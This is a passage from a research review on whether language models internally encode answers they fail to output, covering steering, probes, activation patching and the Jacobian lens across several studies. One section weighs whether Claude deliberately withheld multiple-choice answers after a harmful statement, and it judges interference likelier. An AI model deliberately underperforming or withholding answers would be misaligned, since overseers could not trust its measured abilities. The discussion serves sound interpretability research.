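$$(q_{\text{answer}} + q_{\text{refuse}}) \cdot (k_{\text{correct}} + k_{\text{harm}}).$$

Anthropic found that the product of $q_{\text{answer}}$ and $k_{\text{correct}}$ is strongly positive, which is how the heads find the right option. The product of $q_{\text{refuse}}$ and $k_{\text{harm}}$ is strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature barely interacts with $k_{\text{correct}}$.

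In a made-up example, the right option gets +3 from the first product and −4 from the second, while the wrong option gets +0.5 and −1. The totals are −1 and −0.5, so the wrong option gets 62% of the attention the head divides between the two. Without the refusal feature, the totals are 3 and 0.5, and the right option gets 92%.

Steering against this one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering only the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. The intervention is the same for every question and contains no information about which option is right, so it can't have supplied the answers. Future work could check whether the 7% of questions it didn't fix are the same 7% where the correct-answer feature favoured the wrong option.

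A second intervention raised accuracy to 81% by making the model treat the wrong option as more harmful, but it doesn't meet the same standard because the researchers had to know which option was wrong.

It's less clear that the model was deliberately withholding answers. With two options, guessing would score about 50%, and a model that reliably gave the wrong answer would score close to zero. The model's 48.1% accuracy looks more like interference with its search for the answer, though it could have consistently chosen the wrong answer on some questions. The base model, which hadn't yet been trained as an assistant, still scored 100% after the harmful statement, so the interference probably came from later training.

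### Verdicts and output formats

Developers often use language models to grade other models' work, and the grades can depend on whether the prompt asks for a number or a yes-or-no answer. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the model reaches a stable verdict internally, but format-specific components then distort it.

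For each of five tasks, they traced one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for labels such as "Yes" and "No". They call the shared part the Latent Evaluator and the remaining parts Task Formatters. To test whether the shared part carries the verdict, they saved its activations from a prompt that deserved a high rating. They then inserted these into a label prompt that would normally get a negative answer, and counted how often the answer became positive:

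| Model | Grammar | Inference | Similarity | Reviews | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7%* | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0%* | 4.2% | – | 0% | 22.2%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 7.7%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 5.3%* |

\* 26 pairs of prompts or fewer.

Qwen2.5-7B fits the theory very well. A verdict transferred from a rating prompt to a label prompt came out as "Yes" or "Entailment", never as "5". But in 11 of the 24 combinations, the transfer worked less than 10% of the time.

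Feldhus and colleagues attribute many of these failures to competition between labels. The Task Formatter in Gemma-3-27B spreads its support across the inference task's three labels but mostly supports one label in the similarity task. Label competition doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B never switched on grammar or why Qwen2.5-14B rarely switched on similarity, since both tasks have only two labels. The researchers acknowledge that a transfer could also fail because the supposedly shared verdict takes a different form in each format, but they think the Task Formatter is the likelier cause, partly because steering along a single direction in the same components still changes the output.

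A successful transfer shows that these components can carry a verdict between formats. It doesn't release a verdict that the model already held about the graded text, because the inserted activations come from a different text that deserves a better grade. To show that the model loses a correct verdict, researchers would start with a text that it grades correctly as a number and wrongly as a label, then transfer the verdict for that same text.

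Deleting the Latent Evaluator gives separate evidence that it has a specific role in judgment. Judgments collapsed, while scores on most tests of factual knowledge fell less than when the researchers deleted equally many random components. The deletion was still fairly destructive. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered accuracy on clinical knowledge from 78% to 48%, while random deletions lowered it to 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, deleting the Latent Evaluator reduced clinical knowledge more than random deletions did.

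There is a simpler way to recover some lost information, which is to stop reading only the top answer. Suppose a model gives ratings of 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. It prints "3", but its expected rating is

$$3 \times 0.40 + 4 \times 0.35 + 5 \times 0.25 = 3.85.$$

If the 35% and 25% were on 2 and 1 instead, the model would still print "3", but the expected rating would be 2.15. We can see this difference in the output probabilities without looking inside the model.

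Feldhus and colleagues also read ratings directly from one direction in the Latent Evaluator. On small sets of preference judgments, this beat the printed answers in four of the five models. On Yelp reviews, which already use a scale from 1 to 5, the expected rating did better. Reading ratings this way is useful for grading, but it doesn't change the answer the model gives.

### Facts in long documents

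An early version of the claim that models know more than they output came from research on long prompts. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B a list of 100 random keys with matching random values and asked for the value of one key. In a second task, they hid the answer to a question in one of 30 documents.

Linear probes at the last token predicted where the relevant item was. On the list task, the best layer's probe was almost perfect, even when the model answered incorrectly or said the information wasn't there. Lu and colleagues called this "know but don't tell".

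The probes found the location of the answer, though, not the answer itself. Each value in the list was a random 128-bit identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. A model that copied each digit correctly 99% of the time would reproduce the whole value only about 72% of the time, even if it always located the value correctly. Copying errors could therefore explain some failures, but not those where the model responded that the information was missing. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating information and using it are different abilities.

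They also found that models did worse on positions where the probes needed more layers to locate the item. This resembles the late first step in two-step questions. But they didn't intervene on the models, so the study doesn't show whether moving the location signal earlier would have helped.

### Logic mixed with plausibility

A model can also represent the right answer in a way that overlaps with something irrelevant. For example, the argument "All roses are plants, and some plants have thorns, so some roses have thorns" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tested ten models on arguments like this, and plausibility affected every model's judgments of validity when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

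The paper finds that models represent validity and plausibility along similar directions. Suppose the two directions, *v* and *p*, have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6. The argument about roses might produce a state of $-v + 2p$, meaning invalid but very plausible. A later layer that reads only along *v* gets

$$v \cdot (-v + 2p) = -1 + 2 \times 0.6 = +0.2,$$

and treats the argument as valid. If *v* and *p* were perpendicular, it would get −1 and reach the right verdict.

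Interventions support this account. Adding the plausibility direction changed judgments of validity, and adding the validity direction changed judgments of plausibility. Plausibility affected validity judgments more in models where the two directions were more similar. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* also reports that vectors built to separate the two concepts reduced this effect and made the models' reasoning more accurate. Like the refusal feature in Claude, these vectors target a general source of interference rather than a particular answer.

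Sudheendra and Srivastava's *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a dissociation between models' representations of logical validity and their behaviour. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) cites this paper.

### A preregistered test in a small model

Most of these studies chose at least some details of their interventions after seeing results. In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) instead fixed the thresholds, test problems and wording of the conclusions before collecting data. The model had only 25.7 million parameters, eight layers and a vocabulary of 41 tokens.

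Its task was to predict how one variable changes when someone sets another. For example, if sicker people take more of a drug, dose and health will be negatively correlated even when the drug helps. The prompts included observational records, which showed the variables as they naturally occurred, like the patients' doses and health, and intervention records, which showed what happened after someone set the variable in question. In the test problems, the observed correlation was negative but the real effect was positive.

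*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) had already found that observational records could keep a model from using intervention records. A model trained on both kinds got the direction of the effect right in 18 of 50 problems and reversed it in 19. A model trained only on intervention records got 41 right and reversed 4. When Xun replaced the observational records in the first model's prompts with zeros, its correct answers rose from 16 to 25 out of 33.

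A different prompt therefore elicited the ability. In a larger version with 930 million parameters, observational records still produced more reversals (14 of 44 problems, compared with 3 of 50), but mostly on different problems.

### Where the transplant worked

Xun then tried to get the same effect by patching the model's activations. Xun ran each problem twice, once with the real observational records and once with zeros in their place, and copied the activations at the records' positions from the second run into the first. Let Δ be how steeply the model's prediction rises as the controlled variable increases. The release rate *R* is the usual recovery score for activation patching, calculated from Δ, so 100% means that the patched model has the same Δ as it does when the records are zeros.

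In the preregistered test, transplants in two middle layers had an average release rate of 89%. Transplants at the observational records outperformed those in the comparison group by 0.56 or 0.85, depending on the layers, and both differences were clearly above zero. The copied activations came from blank records, so they probably did not contain the answer themselves.

This shows convincingly that the observational records cause the problem, but it is weaker evidence about where the model keeps an answer. The two prompts differ only in those records, so replacing everything at their positions early in the network is almost the same as patching a whole layer, which nearly guarantees a high score.

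*Evidence-Type Competition* is more informative because it scans all eight layers. Transplants after any of the first four layers had release rates of about 100%, and transplants after the next three had rates of 81% to 92%. Replacing the records removed most of their influence even when only the last layer was left to read them. After the last layer the rate was exactly zero, as it had to be, because no later layer reads those positions. Xun contrasts this zero with the finding that the last layer attends to these records most, and concludes that reading them and influencing the answer are different things. But the large effect one layer earlier suggests that the last layer's reading strongly influences the answer.

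Only 48 of 608 problems met the requirements for the preregistered test, so the 89% describes a small, selected group. *R* also measures how close the model gets to the answer it gives with blank records, and that answer isn't always right.

### Where the automatic release failed

The transplant required someone to know when to use it, so Xun built an automatic version. It combined a detector meant to identify when to intervene with a vector meant to then steer the model toward the right answer.

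The detector appeared to work on calibration data, but in the final test it fired on none of the 2,400 responses where Xun wanted an intervention and on about 7% of those that didn't need one. The system therefore gave the same answers as the original model on the problems it was meant to fix. Xun at first recorded that the injection had disturbed the model without helping, and corrected this only after checking how often the detector had fired. The same problems could affect any method that intervenes selectively, including the probe-gated audit of question leakage in Qwen.

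The detector may sometimes have been right not to fire. Xun had trained it to fire when blanking the observational records would raise Δ by more than 0.05. In a preliminary test on 50 problems, blanking them changed Δ by at least that much in only 11. If the final problems were similar, the detector should not have fired on most of them.

Xun next removed the detector and added the vector every time. To summarise the results, Xun fitted a line to the model's predictions,

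$$\text{predicted effect} = a \times \text{true effect} + b,$$

where a perfect model would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. To count as a success, the intervention had to lower the offset *b* to 0.08.

| | No vector | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset *b* | 0.382 | 0.311 | 0.264 |
| Slope *a* | 0.824 | 0.677 | 0.572 |
| Offset as a share of the original | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| Slope as a share of the original | 100% | 82% | 69% |

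Xun interprets the falling offset as a partial release that levels off well short of the target. But the slope fell by the same proportion, and making every prediction 31% smaller would cause both drops without correcting any prediction. The vector may therefore have released nothing. The count of right and wrong answers fits this explanation, since one problem went from wrong to right and another went from right to wrong.

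The target may also have been impossible to reach by removing the influence of observational records. The 50 final problems appear to be the same textbook causal problems that Xun used in *Evidence-Type Competition*. Both sets have 23 problems with a positive effect and 27 with a negative one, and the same model reversed 25 of the 27 negative ones each time. In that paper, even the model trained only on intervention records had an offset of 0.233 and reversed 24 of the 27. Xun's explanation at the time was that every effect in training had been positive, so the models had learned to predict positive effects. A vector that perfectly cancelled the influence of the observational records would not remove that tendency.

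Xun concludes that the whole family of linear release directions is insufficient at this site. That goes too far, because the successful transplant is itself an addition. At a single layer, with *h* for the state at one position,

$$h_{\text{real}} + (h_{\text{zero}} - h_{\text{real}}) = h_{\text{zero}}.$$

The main difference is that the transplant in effect adds a separate vector at each position, while the automatic version averaged these vectors and added the result everywhere. The experiment tested shared vectors only at full strength or below. To find out whether averaging caused the failure, Xun would need to run the full transplant on the final 50 problems and measure its offset. If the transplant also failed to reach 0.08, those problems had too little to release.

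Preregistration kept Xun from lowering the threshold or presenting a failure as a success, but it couldn't guarantee that the threshold was achievable. Xun also cautions that the numbers apply to one small model and a synthetic task, and that a nonlinear intervention or one spread over several sites might work.

### What a successful release needs

Where information sits in a model is a poor guide to whether intervening there will help. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in maths across ten combinations of model and task. It compared how often errors peaked in the last quarter of the network with how often steering changed the sign on new problems. One preregistered prediction was that the model with the best-localised errors would respond least to steering. Of the 29 predictions the paper scored, 23 held up. As predicted, steering barely worked in one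 model, Phi.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) found a similar gap when it tested Gemma for the realization effect, in which people take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have locked in. The researchers could read the relevant condition from Gemma's activations, but steering along that representation didn't control the model's choices.

Releasing an answer therefore requires a usable answer and an obstacle that researchers can identify and remove. Changing the prompt is a good first check. Claude answered every question when nobody mentioned harm, so there were many answers to recover. In Xun's preliminary test, blanking the misleading records made little difference on 39 of 50 problems, and making the same change inside the model could hardly have helped more.

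Researchers also need to choose the intervention without using the answers to the questions they test. They can choose its layers, direction and strength on one set of questions, then apply the same intervention to another set. If they find it by searching over hundreds of patches, they should search equally long for the comparison intervention. An intervention that only releases encoded answers should have no effect on questions the model has no means of answering, while one that supplies the answer will often appear to work on them.

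The model should also keep its other correct answers, and any detector has to fire on the failures it was built for. Studies can report how often the detector fired, as Xun eventually did, by adding one column to a table.

In many cases, letting the model write out its reasoning will be more effective than repairing the network internally. In the study of logical validity, every model scored above 89% with step-by-step reasoning. The models may have worked out the verdicts as they wrote, rather than already holding them. Still, an internal repair should have to outperform step-by-step reasoning before anyone claims that the answer was inaccessible without the repair.

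## When does an internal answer count as knowledge?

Researchers use different standards for whether a model knows something. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, count a fact as known if some score computed from the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. The score can come from a probe, so an answer can count as known even if the model never gives it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, set a stricter standard, but for computation rather than knowledge. They say a model has computed a quantity only if it uses that quantity to form its output.

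Most benchmarks measure only a model's outputs, so a model counts as knowing a fact if it answers correctly when asked. Gekhman and colleagues trace this practice to fill-in-the-blank tests from 2019. Mao and colleagues suggest sampling the original model many times, which is a more lenient version of the same approach.

### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues start from a question *q* and a set of plausible answers, some right and some wrong. They pair every right answer with every wrong one. If Ω is the set of pairs and *S* is a scoring method, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

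$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\,\tilde a)\,\in\,\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

A random ranking would score about 0.5 on average. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, although the experiments used only one wording per question to save computation.

Their external scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability of generating the answer, and another is that probability adjusted for length. For P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "True" as the score. Their internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations after it reads the question and a proposed answer. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

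One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", posed to Gemma 2 9B. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
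| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as a correct ranking.

The probe gets a perfect score here because the definition only requires it to put the answers in the right order. But it gives "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being right and "Volvo" 8%, so judging each answer separately with a 50% cutoff would reject both.

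That is still more demanding than predicting whether a model's answer is right, as Liu and colleagues did, because the probe has to rank the right answers above the wrong ones.

### Right answers the model almost never gives

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, which they chose because the answers are hard to guess. The probe beat every external score on every topic in every model. The relative gap averaged 40%, which is the size of a rise in *K* from 0.5 to 0.7, for example. The average was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

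They also sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of questions every sample was wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list themselves, and the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. The model might still generate some of these answers if sampled more, but too rarely to be useful in practice. An answer with a 0.1% chance per attempt, for example, would be missing from 1,000 samples about 37% of the time.

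The 9% is too high to be due to luck. Each spouse question had roughly 220 different candidate answers, judging by the counts in the paper's appendix, and a random ranking would put the right one first about 0.5% of the time.

However, the probe might have learned to prefer names that look genuine instead of recognizing the fact itself. Its positive training examples were right answers that the model gave as its top choice, and its negative examples were wrong answers sampled at a high temperature. The added answers came from a database of real people and companies, while some of the model's wrong answers may have been made up. A good control would be to add the right answer to a different question, such as somebody else's spouse. If the probe often ranked that name first as well, it would be detecting real names rather than who is married to whom.

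Adding the right answer by hand also limits what the result means. When the researchers picked the sampled answer with the highest probe score, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they also added right answers that were missing from the samples, it rose to 32.0%. Most of the improvement to 32.0% therefore depends on already having the right answers. The probe can identify the right answer from the model's activations once someone supplies it, but nothing in the experiment makes the model produce that answer.

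Some of this recognition can be detected without a probe. P(True) beat the other external scores in every setting, so the models could often confirm answers that they were unlikely to generate. Similarly, Rana's near misses, which the models got right as multiple choice, made up 52% to 60% of the wrong answers in the three larger models. True-or-false and multiple-choice questions are both ordinary prompts, so a model can fail to answer an open question and still pass a reasonable test of expression.

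Better prompts might shrink the gap further, since the definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score and the study tried only three. Rana also cites work by Park, Pyun and Jo that found almost no gap between internal and expressed knowledge on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice benchmarks. Perhaps much of what Gekhman and colleagues measured is a difficulty with producing names, which disappears when the model is given the options.

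### Decodable but not used

Darade and Thorat trained small transformers from scratch to find single digits of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, and the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

With *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15, so the answer is 15. Three models, trained from different random starting points, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base they hadn't seen.

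A model might follow the formula by computing $B^D$, dividing, rounding down and taking the remainder. At the position of *D* in the prompt, which comes after *N* and *B*, linear probes recovered $B^D$ perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in the quotient. A linear formula using the raw values of *N*, *B* and *D* explained only 50%. The model therefore appeared to do the division at that position and pass the result to the output.

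To test this, the researchers replaced what the output positions read from *D*'s position with what they would have read there in another prompt. Suppose the other prompt has *N* = 100 and the same *B* and *D*. Its quotient is 6.25, so if the output positions read the quotient from *D*'s position, the answer should change from 15 to 6.

| What differed in the other prompt | Kept its original answer | Switched to the other prompt's answer |
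|---|---|---|
| Only *N* | 100% | 0% |
| Only *B* | 100% | 0% |
| Only *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

The output used the information about which digit to report but did not use the quotient. When Darade and Thorat also blocked the output from reading *D*'s position in layers 4 to 9, where the quotient was still easy to decode, accuracy stayed at 99.75%.

They then ran their probes on untrained networks and could still decode the quotient to a substantial degree, in some cases nearly as well as after training. An untrained network hasn't learned division, so a good probe score can come from how the network mixes its inputs.

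The result shows that the models don't get their answer from the quotient the probe found, but they may still compute the quotient somewhere else. The researchers didn't work out how the output positions combine *N*, *B* and *D*, and they say their result doesn't rule out the textbook method.

However, a standard for unspoken knowledge can't require a model to use the answer in the run where it fails, because then hardly any wrong output could conceal knowledge. It is more sensible to require that the model use the same representation when it succeeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku met this requirement in the experiment where steering against a refusal feature restored its multiple-choice answers.

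### What a model can report

A model can also use information that isn't in a form it can report. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Claude models (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). Their Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction in the residual stream, and typically only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the states that can be built from such small sets of directions.

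In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5% of trials. That fell to zero when the researchers kept the relevant J-space coordinates fixed.

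Some of this follows from the definition of the lens, which picks out directions that affect what the model says. But the other 93% could also have affected the report, and it barely did. A probe that relied on that 93% might identify the concept very well, even though that part has almost no influence on what the model reports.

Another experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. Claude continued the text and broke its lines at about the right column. No numbers appeared in the J-space as it did so, and an intervention that would have changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, Claude answered "46", numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same intervention changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, the intervention changed the answer from "F" to "S".

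So the model was using the line length all along, and asking it a question made the length available to report. Reading a model's activations during one task is therefore not enough to conclude that it couldn't give the answer in another.

The J-space also seems to matter more for producing facts than for recognising them. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its most active directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on MMLU, where the options are given. On TriviaQA, where the model has to come up with the answer, it fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says Claude can recall simple facts without the J-space, but the TriviaQA result suggests this doesn't apply to all facts.

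A blank reading from the Jacobian lens is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't stored an answer. The lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name, and interventions on number words often failed. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way the lens misses. Either would make it harder to look for a stored "2".

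### A remembered answer or an ability to solve the problem

If better experiments confirmed that Qwen had stored "2" as the answer to question 213, the model would have real information about the question, but that wouldn't mean it could sum the series.

Small changes to the problem would show the difference. If the sum starts at *n* = *k* instead of 1, the same cancellation gives

$$\sum_{n=k}^{\infty} \frac{F_{n+1}}{F_n F_{n+2}} = \frac{1}{F_k} + \frac{1}{F_{k+1}}.$$

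Starting at 2 gives 3/2, and starting at 3 gives 5/6. The method also works for the Lucas numbers, which follow the same rule as the Fibonacci numbers but begin 1, 3, 4, 7, and there the sum is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. A model that can do the cancellation should get all of these right, while one that has only memorised question 213 is unlikely to get any right and might answer "2" every time.

The memorised answer arguably still counts as knowledge. We say that people know the capital of France without expecting them to derive it, and many people know 7 × 8 by rote. Gekhman and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on how a model arrived at a fact. The model could even use a stored "2" to check its working.

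But Qwen didn't use it that way. In the amplified run, it answered 2 even though the partial sums it had just listed were already higher. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out related facts. For example, they say that knowing Paris is the capital of France may also require knowing that Paris is a city in France. In Qwen's case, a related fact is that these partial sums can't exceed the total.

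It seems fairest to say that such a model would know the answer to question 213 but not the mathematics. How much this matters depends on the purpose. The stored answer is what someone investigating contamination is looking for, but it shouldn't count when someone uses MATH-500 to measure mathematical ability.

A model can also be able to work out an answer that it has not stored. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and applied the Jacobian lens across its layers. At the final position, the lens's top result was first 21, then 42, and then the answer, 49. Patching experiments confirmed that these values affected the calculation at about the depths where they appeared. These results can be explained without assuming that the model had memorised 49.

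### Telling a revealed answer from an inserted one

Yan and colleagues chose the neurons behind question 213 partly by their link to the correct answer, so amplification could have inserted the "2". It could also have released a stored answer, or simply disturbed a model that was already close to giving it. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Test | Releases a stored answer | Inserts the answer | Disturbs the model |
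|---|---|---|---|
| Select neurons using a wrong answer, such as "5" | "5" stays rare | "5" appears about as often as "2" did | "2" appears as often as with the original neurons |
| Amplify random neurons with equally large activations | Little effect | Little effect | "2" appears about as often |
| Select neurons in the same way for new questions whose answer is also 2 | No gain on questions the model can't solve | "2" appears about as often as on question 213 | A gain only where "2" was already a close candidate |
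| Reword question 213 | The effect weakens if the memory depends on the wording | The effect persists | The effect persists if "2" is still a close candidate |
| Sample the unmodified model many times | "2" may be rare, but more common than on similar questions with other answers | "2" needn't be any more common than on those questions | "2" is already fairly common |

Rana ran a test much like the one with a wrong answer. For questions that models had answered wrongly, Rana shifted the residual stream from the average state for the wrong answer to the average state for the right one. Shifts near the end of the network corrected 83% to 97% of the answers, depending on the model, while random shifts of the same size produced the right answer only 2% to 4% of the time. But shifting the stream towards a randomly chosen other answer produced that answer 82% to 95% of the time. The intervention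 can make a model output almost any answer on the list, so its success with right answers isn't evidence that the model held them.

For question 213, the neurons selected for "5" might be mostly the same as those selected for "2", since the choice of answer may have affected only one or two of the ten. Researchers should report the overlap and separately amplify only the neurons that differ. If amplifying the set selected for "5" still produces "2", the original experiment's success did not depend on linking the neurons to the right answer.

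Comparing against random neurons tests whether the choice of neurons matters. It can't show whether an intervention releases an answer the model already held or inserts a new one, because both depend on choosing the right neurons. It would be better to match the random neurons on the size of each neuron's contribution (its activation multiplied by the length of its value vector) than on activation alone.

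New questions need some care too. One example with the answer 2 is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{3\,L_{n+1}}{2\,L_n L_{n+2}} = \frac{3}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{3}\right) = 2,$$

where $L_n$ are the Lucas numbers. Researchers would first have to check that the model fails on such questions over many attempts, or a gain could come from helping it with a calculation it can nearly do. They could also keep the neurons from question 213 and ask for the plain Lucas sum, 4/3. If amplification makes the model answer "2" there, it is pushing that answer regardless of the question. If it makes the model answer 4/3, it has probably improved the model's problem-solving, which would be interesting but wouldn't involve a stored answer.

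Rewording the question gives more evidence about what the model has stored. The question could avoid the word "Fibonacci" and define a sequence that starts 1, 1 and adds the last two terms each time. If amplification worked only with the original wording, that would suggest a memorised text. If it also worked with the new wording, the model might have stored the fact more flexibly, or the neurons might be inserting "2" both times. Interpreting this test therefore depends on the result with "5".

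Sampling the unmodified model takes the least effort of any test and should come first. Twenty attempts without a "2" would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 attempts, the limit falls to 0.3%. The attempts should cover several prompts, including one that offers "2" in a list of options and one that asks whether 2 is correct. But even 1,000 failures wouldn't rule out a stored answer, if Gekhman and colleagues are right that models can hold answers they almost never generate.

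The rate of correct answers should also be compared with the rate expected from guessing. Suppose the model correctly answers "2" in 30% of attempts at question 213. If it also says "2" about 30% of the time on unfamiliar series with other answers, it is probably guessing. If it says "2" only 3% of the time on those series, it has some information about question 213 and can already express that information without amplification.
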